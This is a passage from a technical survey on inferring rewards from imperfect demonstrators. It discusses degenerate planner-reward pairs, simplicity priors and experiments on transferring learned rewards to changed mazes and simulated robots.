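The prior favours a degenerate pair over the true one only if the true pair is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and give informal arguments. A realistic planner must include detailed facts about biases, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. Judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and the same person's judgement can change. And nobody has found a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour, despite a long search.

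Critics reply that the true pair can be complicated and still be the simplest explanation. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that generates it might apply a biased planner to a reward. Each degenerate pair would then be slightly longer than the true one, because it has to contain the policy.

One argument for the conjecture is that the true pair determines how much reward a person loses with each decision, compared with the best available one. The degenerate pairs make this loss trivial (zero everywhere, or 1 at every step). A pair that determines both the policy and a complicated pattern of losses must be at least as long as the shortest program that outputs both. This bound is correct, but the shortest program for the policy might already contain the losses, so the conjecture remains open.

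Another objection is that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. Physicists explain events with laws and initial conditions, and a degenerate theory could put the whole history of the universe into either one. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* replies that physical theories with identical predictions are interchangeable for anyone who only wants to predict, but opposite rewards are not interchangeable for a machine that will act on one of them. The analogy still partly holds, because physicists also use laws to answer questions about events that never happened.

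### What the pairs predict

If π covers every situation the demonstrator could face, all compatible planner-reward pairs predict the same behaviour. Their predictions differ under reward transfer, which takes the reward from its pair and gives it to a different planner.

If the learner has seen behaviour in only some environments, the pairs can also make different predictions. In the moved-wall example, the demonstrator reached the goal through B in training, and the wall then moved from C to B. The planner now takes both the reward and the environment as inputs.

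| Pair that fits the training behaviour | Prediction after the wall moves | An optimal planner with the same reward |
|---|---|---|
| optimal planner, 1 at the goal | takes the open route through C | takes the open route through C |
| indifferent planner that repeats the old policy, 0 everywhere | pushes the wall | has no preference |
| greedy planner, 1 for each demonstrated action | pushes the wall | pushes the wall |
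| planner that minimizes reward, −1 at the goal | takes the open route through C | avoids the goal |

If the demonstrator takes the open route, a single new demonstration rules out the two pairs that predict pushing the wall. No demonstration can rule out the negated pair, because it makes the same predictions as the true pair in every environment. The same is true of a zero reward paired with a planner that ignores its reward and always heads for the goal. Varied dynamics can rule out shaped rewards when the learner knows the planner, but they cannot rule out either of these pairs.

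A simplicity prior is more useful for predicting the demonstrator's actions than for identifying its reward. Writing out a policy for a 10 by 10 grid with five actions can take about 230 bits, so policies for 20 different grids can take about 4,600. A program that plans a route to one goal has the same length however many grids it covers. With enough grids, the prior favours programs that plan over programs that list actions, and the planning programs should predict better in a new grid. The prior still does not determine which part of a planning program is the demonstrator's reward.

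### Fixing the planner in advance

Practical IRL methods assume the demonstrator is optimal or soft-optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they define what counts as a mistake and cannot be inferred from observations alone. They do not object to these assumptions and hope researchers will find minimal ones. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* goes further by treating the claim that an agent has preferences as an interpretation, not a fact about the world.

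A researcher who assumes that the planner is optimal rules out the negated pair, unless the reward makes every policy equally good. This assumption still allows the reward that gives 1 for each action π takes, but requiring the reward to depend only on the state rules that out. Simplicity can therefore help after the researcher has fixed the planner, but it cannot replace that step.

If we assume the wrong model of how a demonstrator plans, we can misread mistakes as preferences. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Using a model that allows only random mistakes, we cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later. Using one in which people overvalue immediate rewards, we might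 infer that the student enjoys writing late at night.

A demonstrator's mistakes can help a learner infer the reward if the learner models them correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a hole and two rewards of different sizes. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so a learner can't infer anything about the rewards from that choice. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a learner that knows about the optimism can tell which reward is larger.

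### Learning the planner and the reward together

Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could infer the planner from data. They modeled the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward and computes a policy with an approximate version of value iteration, a standard planning algorithm. They assumed a demonstrator plans the same way across similar environments. This assumption does not exclude the negated pair, so each version of their method adds another.

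In one version, the learner is given the rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 grids. It trains the planner on those, then keeps the planner fixed and infers the rewards for the other 1,000. In the other version, it is given none but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

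The 12 simulated demonstrators moved around 14 by 14 grids with seven rewarded squares. One was optimal, one was short-sighted, two overvalued immediate rewards, one was overconfident about the effects of its actions and one was underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these. All the inferred rewards depended only on the state, with no penalty on their size.

The table averages the results for individual demonstrators. The reward columns show the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner collected using the inferred reward. The last column shows how often each method predicted the demonstrator's action after the walls moved. Where Shah and colleagues tried two training schedules, the table gives the one with the higher scores.

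| Method | Reward, no noise | Reward, noise | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| assume an optimal demonstrator | 86.6% | 47.4% | 58.8% |
| assume a soft-optimal demonstrator | 74.6% | 84.8% | 59.4% |
| learn the planner from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 60.0% |
| start near optimal, then learn both | 87.0% | 85.8% | 61.2% |
| learn both from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 69.1% |
| exact soft value iteration | 95.8% | 48.1% | 24.1% |

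When the demonstrators had no noise, learning the planner did about as well as assuming an optimal one, although five of the six demonstrators were biased. Most of the overall advantage came from not having to know in advance whether the demonstrator was noisy. Learning a bias helped most clearly with the two noisy demonstrators that overvalued immediate rewards. The version with known rewards reached about 99% for both, compared with 77% and 75% for the better of the two fixed assumptions.

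Learning both the planner and the reward from scratch gave the best predictions but the worst reward, which was nearly worthless. Predictive accuracy would therefore have been a poor way to choose a method. The reward score was the same for all 12 demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred reward did not depend on the demonstrator, as with an indifferent planner. The exact planner inferred excellent rewards from demonstrators without noise, but its predictions were little better than guessing among five actions. Shah and colleagues note that high accuracy is difficult because several actions are often equally good.

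Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. With an optimal demonstrator, exact planning reached 98.1%, while their two learning methods reached about 87% and 86%. But when the same demonstrator was noisy, exact planning reached only 8.7%, and its average over all 12 demonstrators was 71.9%, lower than either learning method's average. The conclusion therefore holds mainly for demonstrators without noise. The experiment did not include a copied policy or a reward that could depend on actions, so it does not show whether simplicity helped with the new walls.

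### Recent work on imperfect demonstrators

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) also uses behaviour with known rewards, but applies supervised learning to predict the reward directly from the behaviour, without a planner. The paper reports near-perfect results on an earlier benchmark for suboptimal behaviour. In simulated robot tasks, the method inferred rewards as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, however poor they were. It requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training examples, so it could infer the wrong reward when a demonstrator makes a new kind of mistake.

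Limits on how bad the demonstrators are can replace known rewards. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give the learner a maximum loss ε for each demonstrator and keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. Suppose a demonstrator repeatedly chooses between actions a and b, picks a 90% of the time, and loses at most 0.2 per choice on average. If b is better, the average loss is 0.9 times the difference in reward, so the difference is at most about 0.22. Adding a second demonstrator who always picks a and has a limit of 0.05 lowers that maximum to 0.05. The limits exclude strongly negated rewards without requiring a model of how the demonstrators make mistakes.

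Adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of remaining rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that the true optimal policy loses at most ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε under any remaining reward, where d* is the share of time that the optimal policy spends on each state–action pair, d is the same measure for any mixture of the demonstrators, and ε is the mixture's average limit. They also construct cases where this bound is arbitrarily small, yet maximum-entropy IRL and methods that learn from ranked demonstrations infer a reward with substantial error.

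Sparse and constant rewards can still satisfy every limit, so Kim and colleagues add criteria to avoid rewards that do not distinguish the demonstrated behaviour from worse behaviour. Their guarantees hold only under fixed dynamics, so they do not cover reward transfer.

Most methods that model mistakes also assume that the demonstrator's policy stays the same over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead infers rewards from a demonstrator who is still learning the task. The demonstrator's early choices may reflect inexperience, and an inference method that treats every demonstration alike can wrongly attribute them to preferences.

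## Transfer experiments in small decision problems

In a simulated problem with a few dozen states, the researcher chooses the demonstrator's reward and planner, and so knows the demonstrator's goal and how it makes mistakes. A computer can also find the exact optimal policy for an inferred reward. If that policy does badly under the true reward in a new environment, the cause is the inferred reward. In larger problems, the cause could also be a badly trained policy.

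Most of the experiments below date from 2010 to 2018. Each omits at least one arm of the three-way comparison or does not test it in a new environment.

### One rewarded state out of sixteen

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on random problems with 16 states and 4 actions. Any action in state 0 earned a reward of 1, all other actions earned 0, and the agent always started in state 1. They ran AIRL once with a reward that could depend only on the state and once with a reward over state–action pairs. They then drew a new transition matrix at random and planned again with each inferred reward.

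The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, and its policy was optimal under the new dynamics. The state–action version recovered a shaped advantage, and its policy did only slightly better than random actions. The planner and its access to the new dynamics were the same for both rewards, so the difference in performance comes from restricting the reward's inputs.

The experiment tests the simple reward and the unconstrained reward but not a copied policy. The unconstrained reward may be nearly equivalent to a copied policy, since replanning with the advantage as the reward returns the demonstrator's old policy. That policy has little value here because the new transition matrix is unrelated to the old one. A copied policy would probably also have scored about as well as random choice, so the result has little bearing on milder changes to the environment.

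The true reward also satisfied the constraint. Fu and colleagues' uniqueness argument requires deterministic dynamics, and a random transition matrix may not be deterministic. But the demonstrator's action probabilities give three log-odds for each of the 16 states, 48 in total, which is normally more than enough to determine the 16 rewards up to a constant.

### When replanning beats a perfect copy

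An older study includes both a copied policy and a milder change. In *Learning from Demonstrations*, Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013) asked whether estimating a reward is worthwhile when a classifier can copy the demonstrator directly. Their random problems had 50 to 100 states, 5 to 10 actions, and 2 to 5 possible next states per action. The demonstrator was optimal with γ = 0.99, and the learners trained on a single trajectory of 50 to 500 steps.

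Piot and colleagues compared a classifier with two IRL methods, SCIRL and Relative Entropy IRL. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (Klein, Geist and colleagues, 2012) introduced SCIRL, which estimates how much of each feature the demonstrator goes on to collect after taking a given action in a given state. It scores the action by a weighted sum of these totals, fits the weights so that the demonstrated actions score highest, and uses the same weights in the reward. Relative Entropy IRL looks for behaviour that matches the demonstrator's feature totals while staying as close as possible to random behaviour. It needs recordings of a random policy as well as the demonstrations. Piot and colleagues then used exact planning to compute a policy from each method's reward.

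In theory, the classifier looked better. Suppose it picks the wrong action in a share ε of the states the demonstrator visits. Piot and colleagues prove that its loss of value is at most

2‖R‖ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ‖R‖ is the largest reward in absolute value. SCIRL's bound has a similar term, multiplied by a constant that can be much larger, plus another for errors in the feature totals. They conclude that, in theory, there is no specific reason to use IRL. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because SCIRL's bound limits how far the demonstrator falls short under the inferred reward, while the classifier's limits the learner's loss under the true one. The classifier's bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99, an error rate of 1% allows a loss of 200‖R‖, which is the most that any policy can lose.

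The experiments led to a different conclusion. Piot and colleagues tested three kinds of true reward, each on 100 problems with 100 sets of demonstrations per problem. To test transfer, they gave each problem 50 new sets of transition probabilities. Each action could still lead to the same next states, but with different probabilities. They also scored the demonstrator's unchanged policy in the new dynamics to see how well a perfect copy would do.

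| True reward | Original dynamics | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| a random number for every state–action pair | classifier does better as data increase | classifier does better; a perfect copy loses little |
| non-zero for at most 2% of the pairs | IRL improves, classifier gets slightly worse | IRL beats a perfect copy, given enough data |
| a random number for every state | IRL does better | IRL beats a perfect copy with less data |

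Cloning can fail for two reasons, and the score for a perfect copy helps separate them. A classifier trained on one trajectory makes errors, which more data can remove. But even a perfect copy can only match the demonstrator's old policy, and IRL did better than that policy with the two simpler kinds of true reward.

Piot and colleagues explain the pattern by how far ahead the demonstrator has to look. If every state–action pair has its own random reward, the best action depends mostly on the immediate reward, so new transition probabilities rarely change it. With a state-only reward, the best action depends only on the next states, so new transition probabilities change it much more often.

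Piot and colleagues ran the same algorithms on all three kinds of true reward and did not constrain the learned reward to be simple, even when the true reward was. Their study therefore compares a copied policy with an unconstrained learned reward but does not test a learned reward constrained to be simple, so IRL's lead is evidence that replanning helps. The choice of true reward also matters when interpreting other experiments. Fu and colleagues used only sparse or state-only true rewards, and replanning can help a lot in such problems, whatever constraint the learner uses.

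At the end of their paper, Piot and colleagues suggest learning a single reward from demonstrations under several versions of the dynamics. Researchers have taken up this idea since 2022 in work on multiple experts and on choosing where to observe demonstrations.

### A prior that expects few goals

An experimenter can measure how much harm a wrong simplicity prior does by keeping the prior fixed and making the true reward gradually less simple. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) did this for methods that explain behaviour by subgoals. A subgoal is a reward of some fixed size in one state and zero everywhere else. The learner assumes that the demonstrator pursues one subgoal at each step, and must infer which steps share a subgoal and where each subgoal lies.

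The original subgoal method, BNIRL, has a prior that favours few subgoals. A step joins an existing subgoal with probability proportional to the number of steps already assigned to it, and starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant α, so a smaller α favours fewer subgoals. Šošić and colleagues' version also makes nearby states likely to share a subgoal. They included a third version, which runs BNIRL and then gives each state the subgoal of the nearest demonstrated step.

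The random problems had 100 states and 10 actions. Šošić and colleagues picked some states at random, gave each a reward between 0 and 1, and left the rest at zero. The demonstrator took the best action 90% of the time and otherwise took a worse one at random. The learners saw trajectories of 10 steps, without the actions. The comparison included the three subgoal methods, Abbeel and Ng's method, maximum-entropy IRL, and a Bayesian method that infers the policy directly with no reward. The score was the loss of value relative to the optimal policy, over 100 runs.

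When few states carried reward, all three subgoal methods clearly beat the others and needed very few demonstrations. As more states carried reward, BNIRL and its extended version did drastically worse, because the prior that had helped them no longer matched the demonstrator and now hurt their performance. The method that infers the policy directly had large losses on small data sets but was highly accurate on large ones.

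Šošić and colleagues' own version still beat the other methods when rewards were dense, so a false simplicity assumption does not always hurt performance. It still worked well because the number of subgoals has no upper limit. With a separate subgoal for every state, the model can represent any optimal policy, though it is then no longer simple. The prior makes complicated explanations less likely at first, but enough data can outweigh it, whereas no amount of data can remove a hard restriction such as a state-only reward.

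These results are for states the demonstrations did not cover, but the environment and its dynamics stayed the same. The experiment includes all three arms, if the two standard IRL methods count as the less constrained ones. A dense reward that misleads BNIRL in its training problem would presumably also mislead it after the dynamics changed, though the experiment did not test this.

### Rewards that combine features

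A reward can transfer to new states only through features. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started with many simple features and built new ones by joining them with "and". The resulting reward applies to any new environment in which the simple features are defined. Their project videos show the learned policy driving on a stretch of highway not used in training, alongside policies from two methods with linear rewards.

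A year later, the same three researchers published a test with scores in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011). The test used a grid of 32 by 32 cells with objects scattered at random. Each object had an inner and an outer colour. The true reward was positive in cells both within 3 steps of outer colour 1 and within 2 steps of outer colour 2, negative in cells within 3 steps of outer colour 1 only, and zero elsewhere. The other colours did not affect the reward. The learner saw between 4 and 128 demonstrated paths of 8 steps each. The researchers then tested each inferred reward in the training world and in four new worlds with the objects in different places.

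No linear reward fits this rule if each feature measures only one colour. With positive and negative rewards set to 1 and −1, the table shows the weighted sum of "near colour 1" and "near colour 2", plus a constant, that has the smallest maximum error.

| The cell is near | True reward | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| both colours | 1 | 0.5 |
| colour 1 only | −1 | −0.5 |
| colour 2 only | 0 | 0.5 |
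| neither | 0 | −0.5 |

An agent that plans with the linear reward is indifferent between being near a lone object of colour 2 and being near the right pair. Adding the feature "near both colours" fixes this, because the true reward is then linear with two non-zero weights, −1 for being near colour 1 and +2 for being near both. The 2010 method was designed to find such features.

The 2011 method, GPIRL, models the reward as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. It measures the similarity of two states with feature values x and y by

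k(x, y) = β exp(−½ Σ_i Λ_i (x_i − y_i)²),

leaving out a small correction for noise. The weight Λ_i expresses how much feature i matters. If it is zero, the reward ignores that feature. GPIRL fits the rewards and the weights together, with a penalty that pushes the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. To predict the reward of a state in a new world, it uses the fitted rewards of states with similar features.

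With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL's rewards led to policies as good as those from the true reward, and they generalized well to the new worlds. This remained true as Levine and colleagues added more distracting colours. Maximum-entropy IRL with a linear reward did consistently worse. The 2010 method also did consistently worse, probably because it assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, while these demonstrators were noisy.

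The experiment compares two kinds of simplicity, rather than a simple reward with a complex one. The linear reward is simpler in form, while GPIRL favours smooth rewards that depend on few features. GPIRL did better, and its preferences matched the demonstrator's reward more closely. That reward was nearly smooth but not linear, and it used 2 of the 4 available colour features in the smallest version of the task and 2 of 24 in the largest.

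Levine and colleagues also ran the linear method with and without a Laplace prior on its weights. This comparison is cleaner because both versions used the same features and planner. The prior improved the results, but not enough to make up for the wrong form of reward. The test did not include a copied policy. A table listing an action for each cell would have been useless once the objects moved, but a policy that takes the colour distances as inputs could have competed.

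Shehab and colleagues' 2025 tests on altered grids come closer than any other tests in small problems to covering all three arms in a new environment, because the copied policy's score is also the score of one unconstrained reward. Lazzati and Metelli's 2025 grid simulations produced no scores.

### Copied policies in unseen mazes

The most recent benchmark of this kind leaves rewards out and measures only how well imitation transfers. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, argue that the usual test environments hardly differ from the training data. In Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, they recorded one successful episode and blindly replayed its actions in 100 new episodes. The average score was −104.9, above the −110 that counts as solving the task. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot,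 an agent that repeated the demonstrator's action from the most similar recorded state scored 3,530, compared with the demonstrator's 3,536. An agent can therefore score well in these environments without learning anything that would transfer to a changed environment.

Their alternative, Labyrinth, generates mazes and stores them as graphs, with tiles as nodes and open passages as edges. It computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of every maze and rejects any maze that has already appeared, so training, validation and test mazes never share a layout. The agent sees a picture of the whole maze, with the start and goal in different colours. Because the problem is small, Labyrinth can also compute the best action in every tile.

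Gavenski and Rodrigues trained six imitation methods on 100 mazes of 5 by 5 tiles, always with the start at the bottom left and the goal at the top right. Methods that learn by practice could practise only in those mazes. The table gives the percentage of mazes in which the agent reached the goal. DAgger gets the right action from the demonstrator for states that the learner visits. GAIL is adversarial imitation, and BCO and IUPE learn from recordings without actions.

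| Method | Training mazes | Unseen mazes | Same layout, new start | Same layout, new start and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| behaviour cloning | 37 | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| DAgger | 57 | 4 | 62 | 0 |
| GAIL | 61 | 3 | 68 | 0 |
| BCO | 70 | 3 | 73 | 0 |
| SQIL | 4 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| IUPE | 75 | 5 | 80 | 0 |

A new starting position in a known layout caused no difficulty. Every method scored 5% or less with new walls and zero with a new goal, even when the walls were unchanged and the goal was visible in the picture.

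Part of the failure on unseen mazes comes from weak training. Behaviour cloning had solved only 37% of the mazes it trained on. When Gavenski and Rodrigues trained it ten times as long, it solved all the training mazes and 34% of the unseen ones. With a larger image network, it solved 53% of the unseen mazes. They maintain that it still had not learned to navigate, which is plausible given the gap between 100% on training mazes and 53% on unseen ones. But changes to the training set-up raised the unseen score from 2% to 53%, so the original score does not show a fixed limit on what copying can do. Unseen mazes of 3 by 3 tiles were easier, partly because different small mazes often share the same solution, and success on them ranged from 22% to 66%.

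SQIL solved none of the Labyrinth test mazes, where it could not practise. This fits the earlier evidence from Lunar Lander, where it did well after practising from the new start position. But SQIL also failed on nearly all the training mazes, so the lack of practice is only part of the explanation.

None of the six methods infers a reward and plans with it in the test maze. A planner that knew the passages and had a reward of 1 on the goal tile would solve every maze, including those where the goal has moved, if the reward was attached to the goal's colour and not to the top right corner. Both rewards fit the training mazes equally well, since the goal was always in that corner. Both are also state-only with one non-zero weight, so a sparsity penalty would not favour the right one. Whether the agent found the moved goal would therefore depend on the choice of features.

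## Transfer experiments with simulated robots

A simulated robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so researchers train its policy by trial and error, often for millions of steps. Because this training can fail, many also train a policy on the true reward in the new environment and use its score for comparison.

### A moved wall and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on two tasks, changing the maze in one and the robot's body in the other. In the first task, a point mass must reach a goal in a small two-dimensional maze. The way around a wall is on the left in training and on the right in testing, so an agent that repeats its old route runs into the wall. In the second, a four-legged robot called the ant learns to run forwards. For the test, they disabled and shrank its two front legs.

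The demonstrator trained on the true reward, which was hidden from the learner. The learner inferred a reward in the original environment and used it to train a new policy in the changed one. The experiments compared this with a policy that GAIL, the standard adversarial imitation method, had learned in the original environment and that was transferred without retraining. They also tested GAN-GCL, an adversarial IRL method whose discriminator judges whole trajectories instead of single steps.

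In the maze, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. State–action rewards led agents along the old route, which the wall now blocked. The copied policy scored −29.9. The table gives the results for the disabled ant, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Score on the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state–action reward | no forward movement |
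| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state–action reward | −44.8 |
| policy copied by GAIL | −58.8 |

The copied policy was trained with GAIL, an adversarial imitation method, not with behaviour cloning. GAIL was close to optimal on the unmodified ant, so poor copying can't explain its low score on the modified one. The old gait doesn't work with two legs disabled. A cloned policy would probably have failed too, though Fu and colleagues did not test one.

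The state-only version of AIRL probably outperformed the copied policy because its reward could depend only on the state. Practice with the disabled legs alone does not explain the lead, since the state–action version had the same practice and still failed to move forward. However, Fu and colleagues describe AIRL's reward term as linear without saying whether this applies to both versions. If the state–action reward was a more flexible network, the two versions differed in the form of the reward as well as its inputs.

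Restricting GAN-GCL to state-only rewards made almost no difference. Fu and colleagues found that this method had trouble learning a reward even for the original tasks, and restricting the reward's inputs does not fix a poor fit to the demonstrations.

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes the behaviour from AIRL's state-only rewards as optimal or near-optimal. That overstates the result for the ant, which scored 41% as much as an ant trained on the true reward. It did learn a new gait, turning to face the direction of travel and crawling with its two hind legs. The published table doesn't show how much the five runs varied.

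When the environment stayed the same, restricting AIRL to a state-only reward lowered its score most on Half-Cheetah, from 1,839.8 to 891.9 (the demonstrator scored 1,811.2). The score fell by only 12% on the unmodified ant (from 1,238.6 to 1,089.3) and 2% on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. Half-Cheetah had no transfer test, so these results don't show whether the state-only reward would have done better than the unrestricted one after a change of environment.

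### Limiting the information that reaches the discriminator

A state-only reward can still overfit to the demonstrator's path. In a maze, a flexible discriminator can learn to recognize the exact positions the demonstrator passed through, giving a high reward along that path and a low one everywhere else. If a wall is moved so that it blocks the path, this reward still draws the agent back towards the blocked route.

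Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, address this by limiting how much information about the state reaches the discriminator. An encoder first converts each state s into a random code z, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on s. AIRL's reward and shaping terms then receive only codes. During training, the method enforces

E[KL(E(z | s) ‖ N(0, I))] ≤ I_c,

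where E(z | s) is the distribution of codes for state s, N(0, I) is a fixed standard normal distribution, and KL measures how far the first is from the second. The average on the left is an upper bound on the information that the code carries about the state. A penalty weight β rises when the average exceeds I_c and falls when it is below.

If the code is a single number with variance 1 and mean m, its KL term is m²/2, so a limit of 0.5 allows means between −1 and 1. Even if the encoder gives all the demonstrator's states a mean of 1 and all the learner's states a mean of −1, the two sets of codes overlap, so the best guess about which set a code came from is right only 84% of the time. With a limit of 0.05, this falls to 62%. In an imitation task, Peng and colleagues' discriminator levelled off at about 80% accuracy with a limit of 0.5 and became almost perfect without one.

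The limit also tends to make the reward change more gradually across the maze. To give two neighbouring positions very different rewards, the encoder has to place their codes far apart, and it can do this for only a few positions before it exceeds the limit. The limit is closest to simplicity in the sense of a short description, since it restricts neither the number of parameters nor the number of non-zero entries.

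Peng and colleagues tested the method in the C-maze, which they took from Fu and colleagues, and in a larger S-maze with two internal walls. They inferred a reward in each maze and used it to train a new policy in the maze's mirror image. The true reward was minus the distance to the goal, with a penalty of 0.001 times the squared size of the action, so it depended almost entirely on the state. (This formula cannot produce the positive S-maze scores below, so that maze must have used a different reward.)

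Some versions included a gradient penalty, which discourages steep changes in the discriminator's output around demonstrated states. The table shows averages and standard deviations over five runs.

| Source of the reward | Mirrored C-maze | Mirrored S-maze |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL's discriminator | −24.6 ± 7.2 | 1.0 ± 1.3 |
| AIRL | −15.3 ± 7.8 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
| AIRL with gradient penalty | −9.14 ± 0.4 | −0.14 ± 0.3 |
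| AIRL with random codes but no limit | −25.5 ± 7.2 | 62.3 ± 33.2 |
| AIRL with bottleneck | −10.0 ± 2.2 | 74.0 ± 38.7 |
| AIRL with bottleneck and gradient penalty | −9.18 ± 0.4 | 156.5 ± 5.6 |
| demonstrator, for comparison | −5.1 | 153.2 |

In the C-maze, the gradient penalty worked as well as the bottleneck, and combining them did not help further. The improvement there seems to come from a smooth reward, whichever method produces it. The version with random codes but no limit did much worse than the full bottleneck, so the noise alone does not explain the improvement.

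The S-maze results are harder to interpret. The gradient penalty alone did not help, the bottleneck alone worked in some runs, and together they matched the demonstrator. But plain AIRL, with or without the gradient penalty, was too unstable to learn a meaningful reward there. The bottleneck may therefore have helped mainly by stabilizing training, a benefit that could be just as large without transfer. Peng and colleagues also say that removing the bottleneck's information limit hurt performance in both mazes, but the drop in the S-maze was about 12 points with a standard error of about 23, so chance could easily account for it.

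Plain AIRL sometimes failed to transfer in the C-maze, where Fu and colleagues had reported consistent success. The form of the reward may explain the difference. Fu and colleagues used a reward term that was linear in position, so it sloped in one direction across the whole maze and could not trace the demonstrator's path. Peng and colleagues used a neural network with two hidden layers, which can trace that path. If this explanation is right, the original success depended on the linear form as well as on leaving the action out of the reward.

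None of these transfer tests included a copied policy, so they are evidence only about the value of smoothness.

### How the choice of optimizer affects the reward

AIRL trains a policy while it infers the reward, and Zhang and colleagues found that the training algorithm affects how well the reward transfers. They compared two common algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns only from the current policy's recent trials. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses old trials and adds a bonus for randomizing actions.

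On four robot tasks without transfer, AIRL learned faster with SAC and came closer to the demonstrator's performance. But the rewards it inferred with SAC transferred badly. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed a hybrid that infers the reward with PPO in the original environment and uses SAC to train the new policy.

The experiments tested transfer under five changes. The first moved the wall in the point-mass maze, the second transferred the reward from that maze to one with a more complicated layout, and the third transferred a reward from a different maze to the same complicated layout. The fourth disabled two of the ant's legs, and the fifth doubled the length of its legs. Each test used five random seeds and included a policy copied by behaviour cloning, a random policy and a SAC policy trained on the true reward.

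Zhang and colleagues present the results as learning curves, without final scores. When only the wall moved, the rewards inferred with PPO did better than all the alternatives, whichever algorithm trained the new policy. The hybrid was clearly the best in the other four tests and performed almost as well as training on the true reward. Rewards inferred with SAC did poorly even when SAC also trained the new policy.

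The cloned policy performed worse than the hybrid on all five changes, but the hybrid could also train in the new environment. The study did not include a state–action reward, so its results cannot separate the benefit of a simple reward from that of retraining. They do show that a theoretically suitable restriction on the reward can fail in practice if the learner trains its policy with the wrong algorithm.

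Zhang and colleagues blame the bonus SAC gives for acting randomly. As described earlier, this bonus can leave traces of the training dynamics in the reward if the demonstrator is strictly optimal. But AIRL trains its policy on f − log π, which already contains such a bonus, so a policy trained with PPO also moves towards soft-optimal behaviour. SAC adds a second bonus with weight α, so its policy chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q/(1 + α)) and is more random than AIRL's formula assumes. This double counting could distort the learned reward even when the demonstrator is soft-optimal. The demonstrators in the imitation tests were SAC agents, so if the transfer tests used similar ones, double counting is a more plausible explanation than a strictly optimal demonstrator.

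The printed algorithm for the hybrid also has a problem. It transfers the reward log D − log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, D is 1/2 everywhere, so this reward is zero. The experiments presumably used either the learned reward term alone or a D recalculated with the new policy's action probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues argue that most realistic environments satisfy their rank condition, but they acknowledge that the condition can't be tested when the dynamics are unknown. They also checked whether the hybrid's success depended on exactly when training stopped. They took six versions of the maze reward from between 4 and 5 million training steps and six versions of the ant reward from between 9 and 10 million, and all of them transferred well. They report that the ant reward was still changing at 4 million steps, so how long the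 learner trains in the original environment also matters.

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers the same hybrid method, four of the same five changes and the same baselines, including behaviour cloning, so it adds little independent evidence.

### Attempts to repeat the ant test

*f-IRL* (2020) introduces a method that adjusts a state-only reward until the learner visits each state about as often as the demonstrator does. To compare it with AIRL on the disabled ant, the researchers used Fu and colleagues' code for the ant and ran AIRL themselves. They could not match AIRL's published performance, so they used the original figures for AIRL and for the GAIL policy.

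They trained their demonstrator with SAC, gave the learner 16 of its trajectories, and used SAC again to train the disabled ant on the inferred reward. The ant learned to crawl forwards with its disabled legs as supports. This suggests that state-only rewards can transfer to the disabled ant without AIRL. However, Fu and colleagues used TRPO, an older training algorithm, so a higher score than AIRL's published figure could come from a better training algorithm as well as a better reward.

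Zeng and colleagues report that rewards from their maximum-likelihood method also transferred better than those from other IRL and imitation methods in simulated robot tasks. This result is weaker evidence for the state-only restriction than a comparison of state-only and state–action rewards under the same change in environment would be, because the other methods also differ in how they train.

*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes similar changes to the maze and the ant and uses a neural network for the reward. Zhang and colleagues cite it as an example of rewards transferring to environments with different structure or dynamics. *oIRL* (2020) describes transfer to a bigger ant and to one with a single shortened leg. Training on the true reward scored 142.9 with the bigger ant and 335.4 with the shortened leg. Raw scores therefore can't be compared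 between altered robots, and each test needs its own score for the true reward.

### Mazes with traps and unfamiliar goals

In the tests so far, the goal stayed the same while the walls or the robot's body changed. In *TW-CRL*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the goal can appear in new places. Their TrapMaze contains traps that an agent can never leave. The learner starts with 35 successful demonstrations, all ending in the same grid cell.

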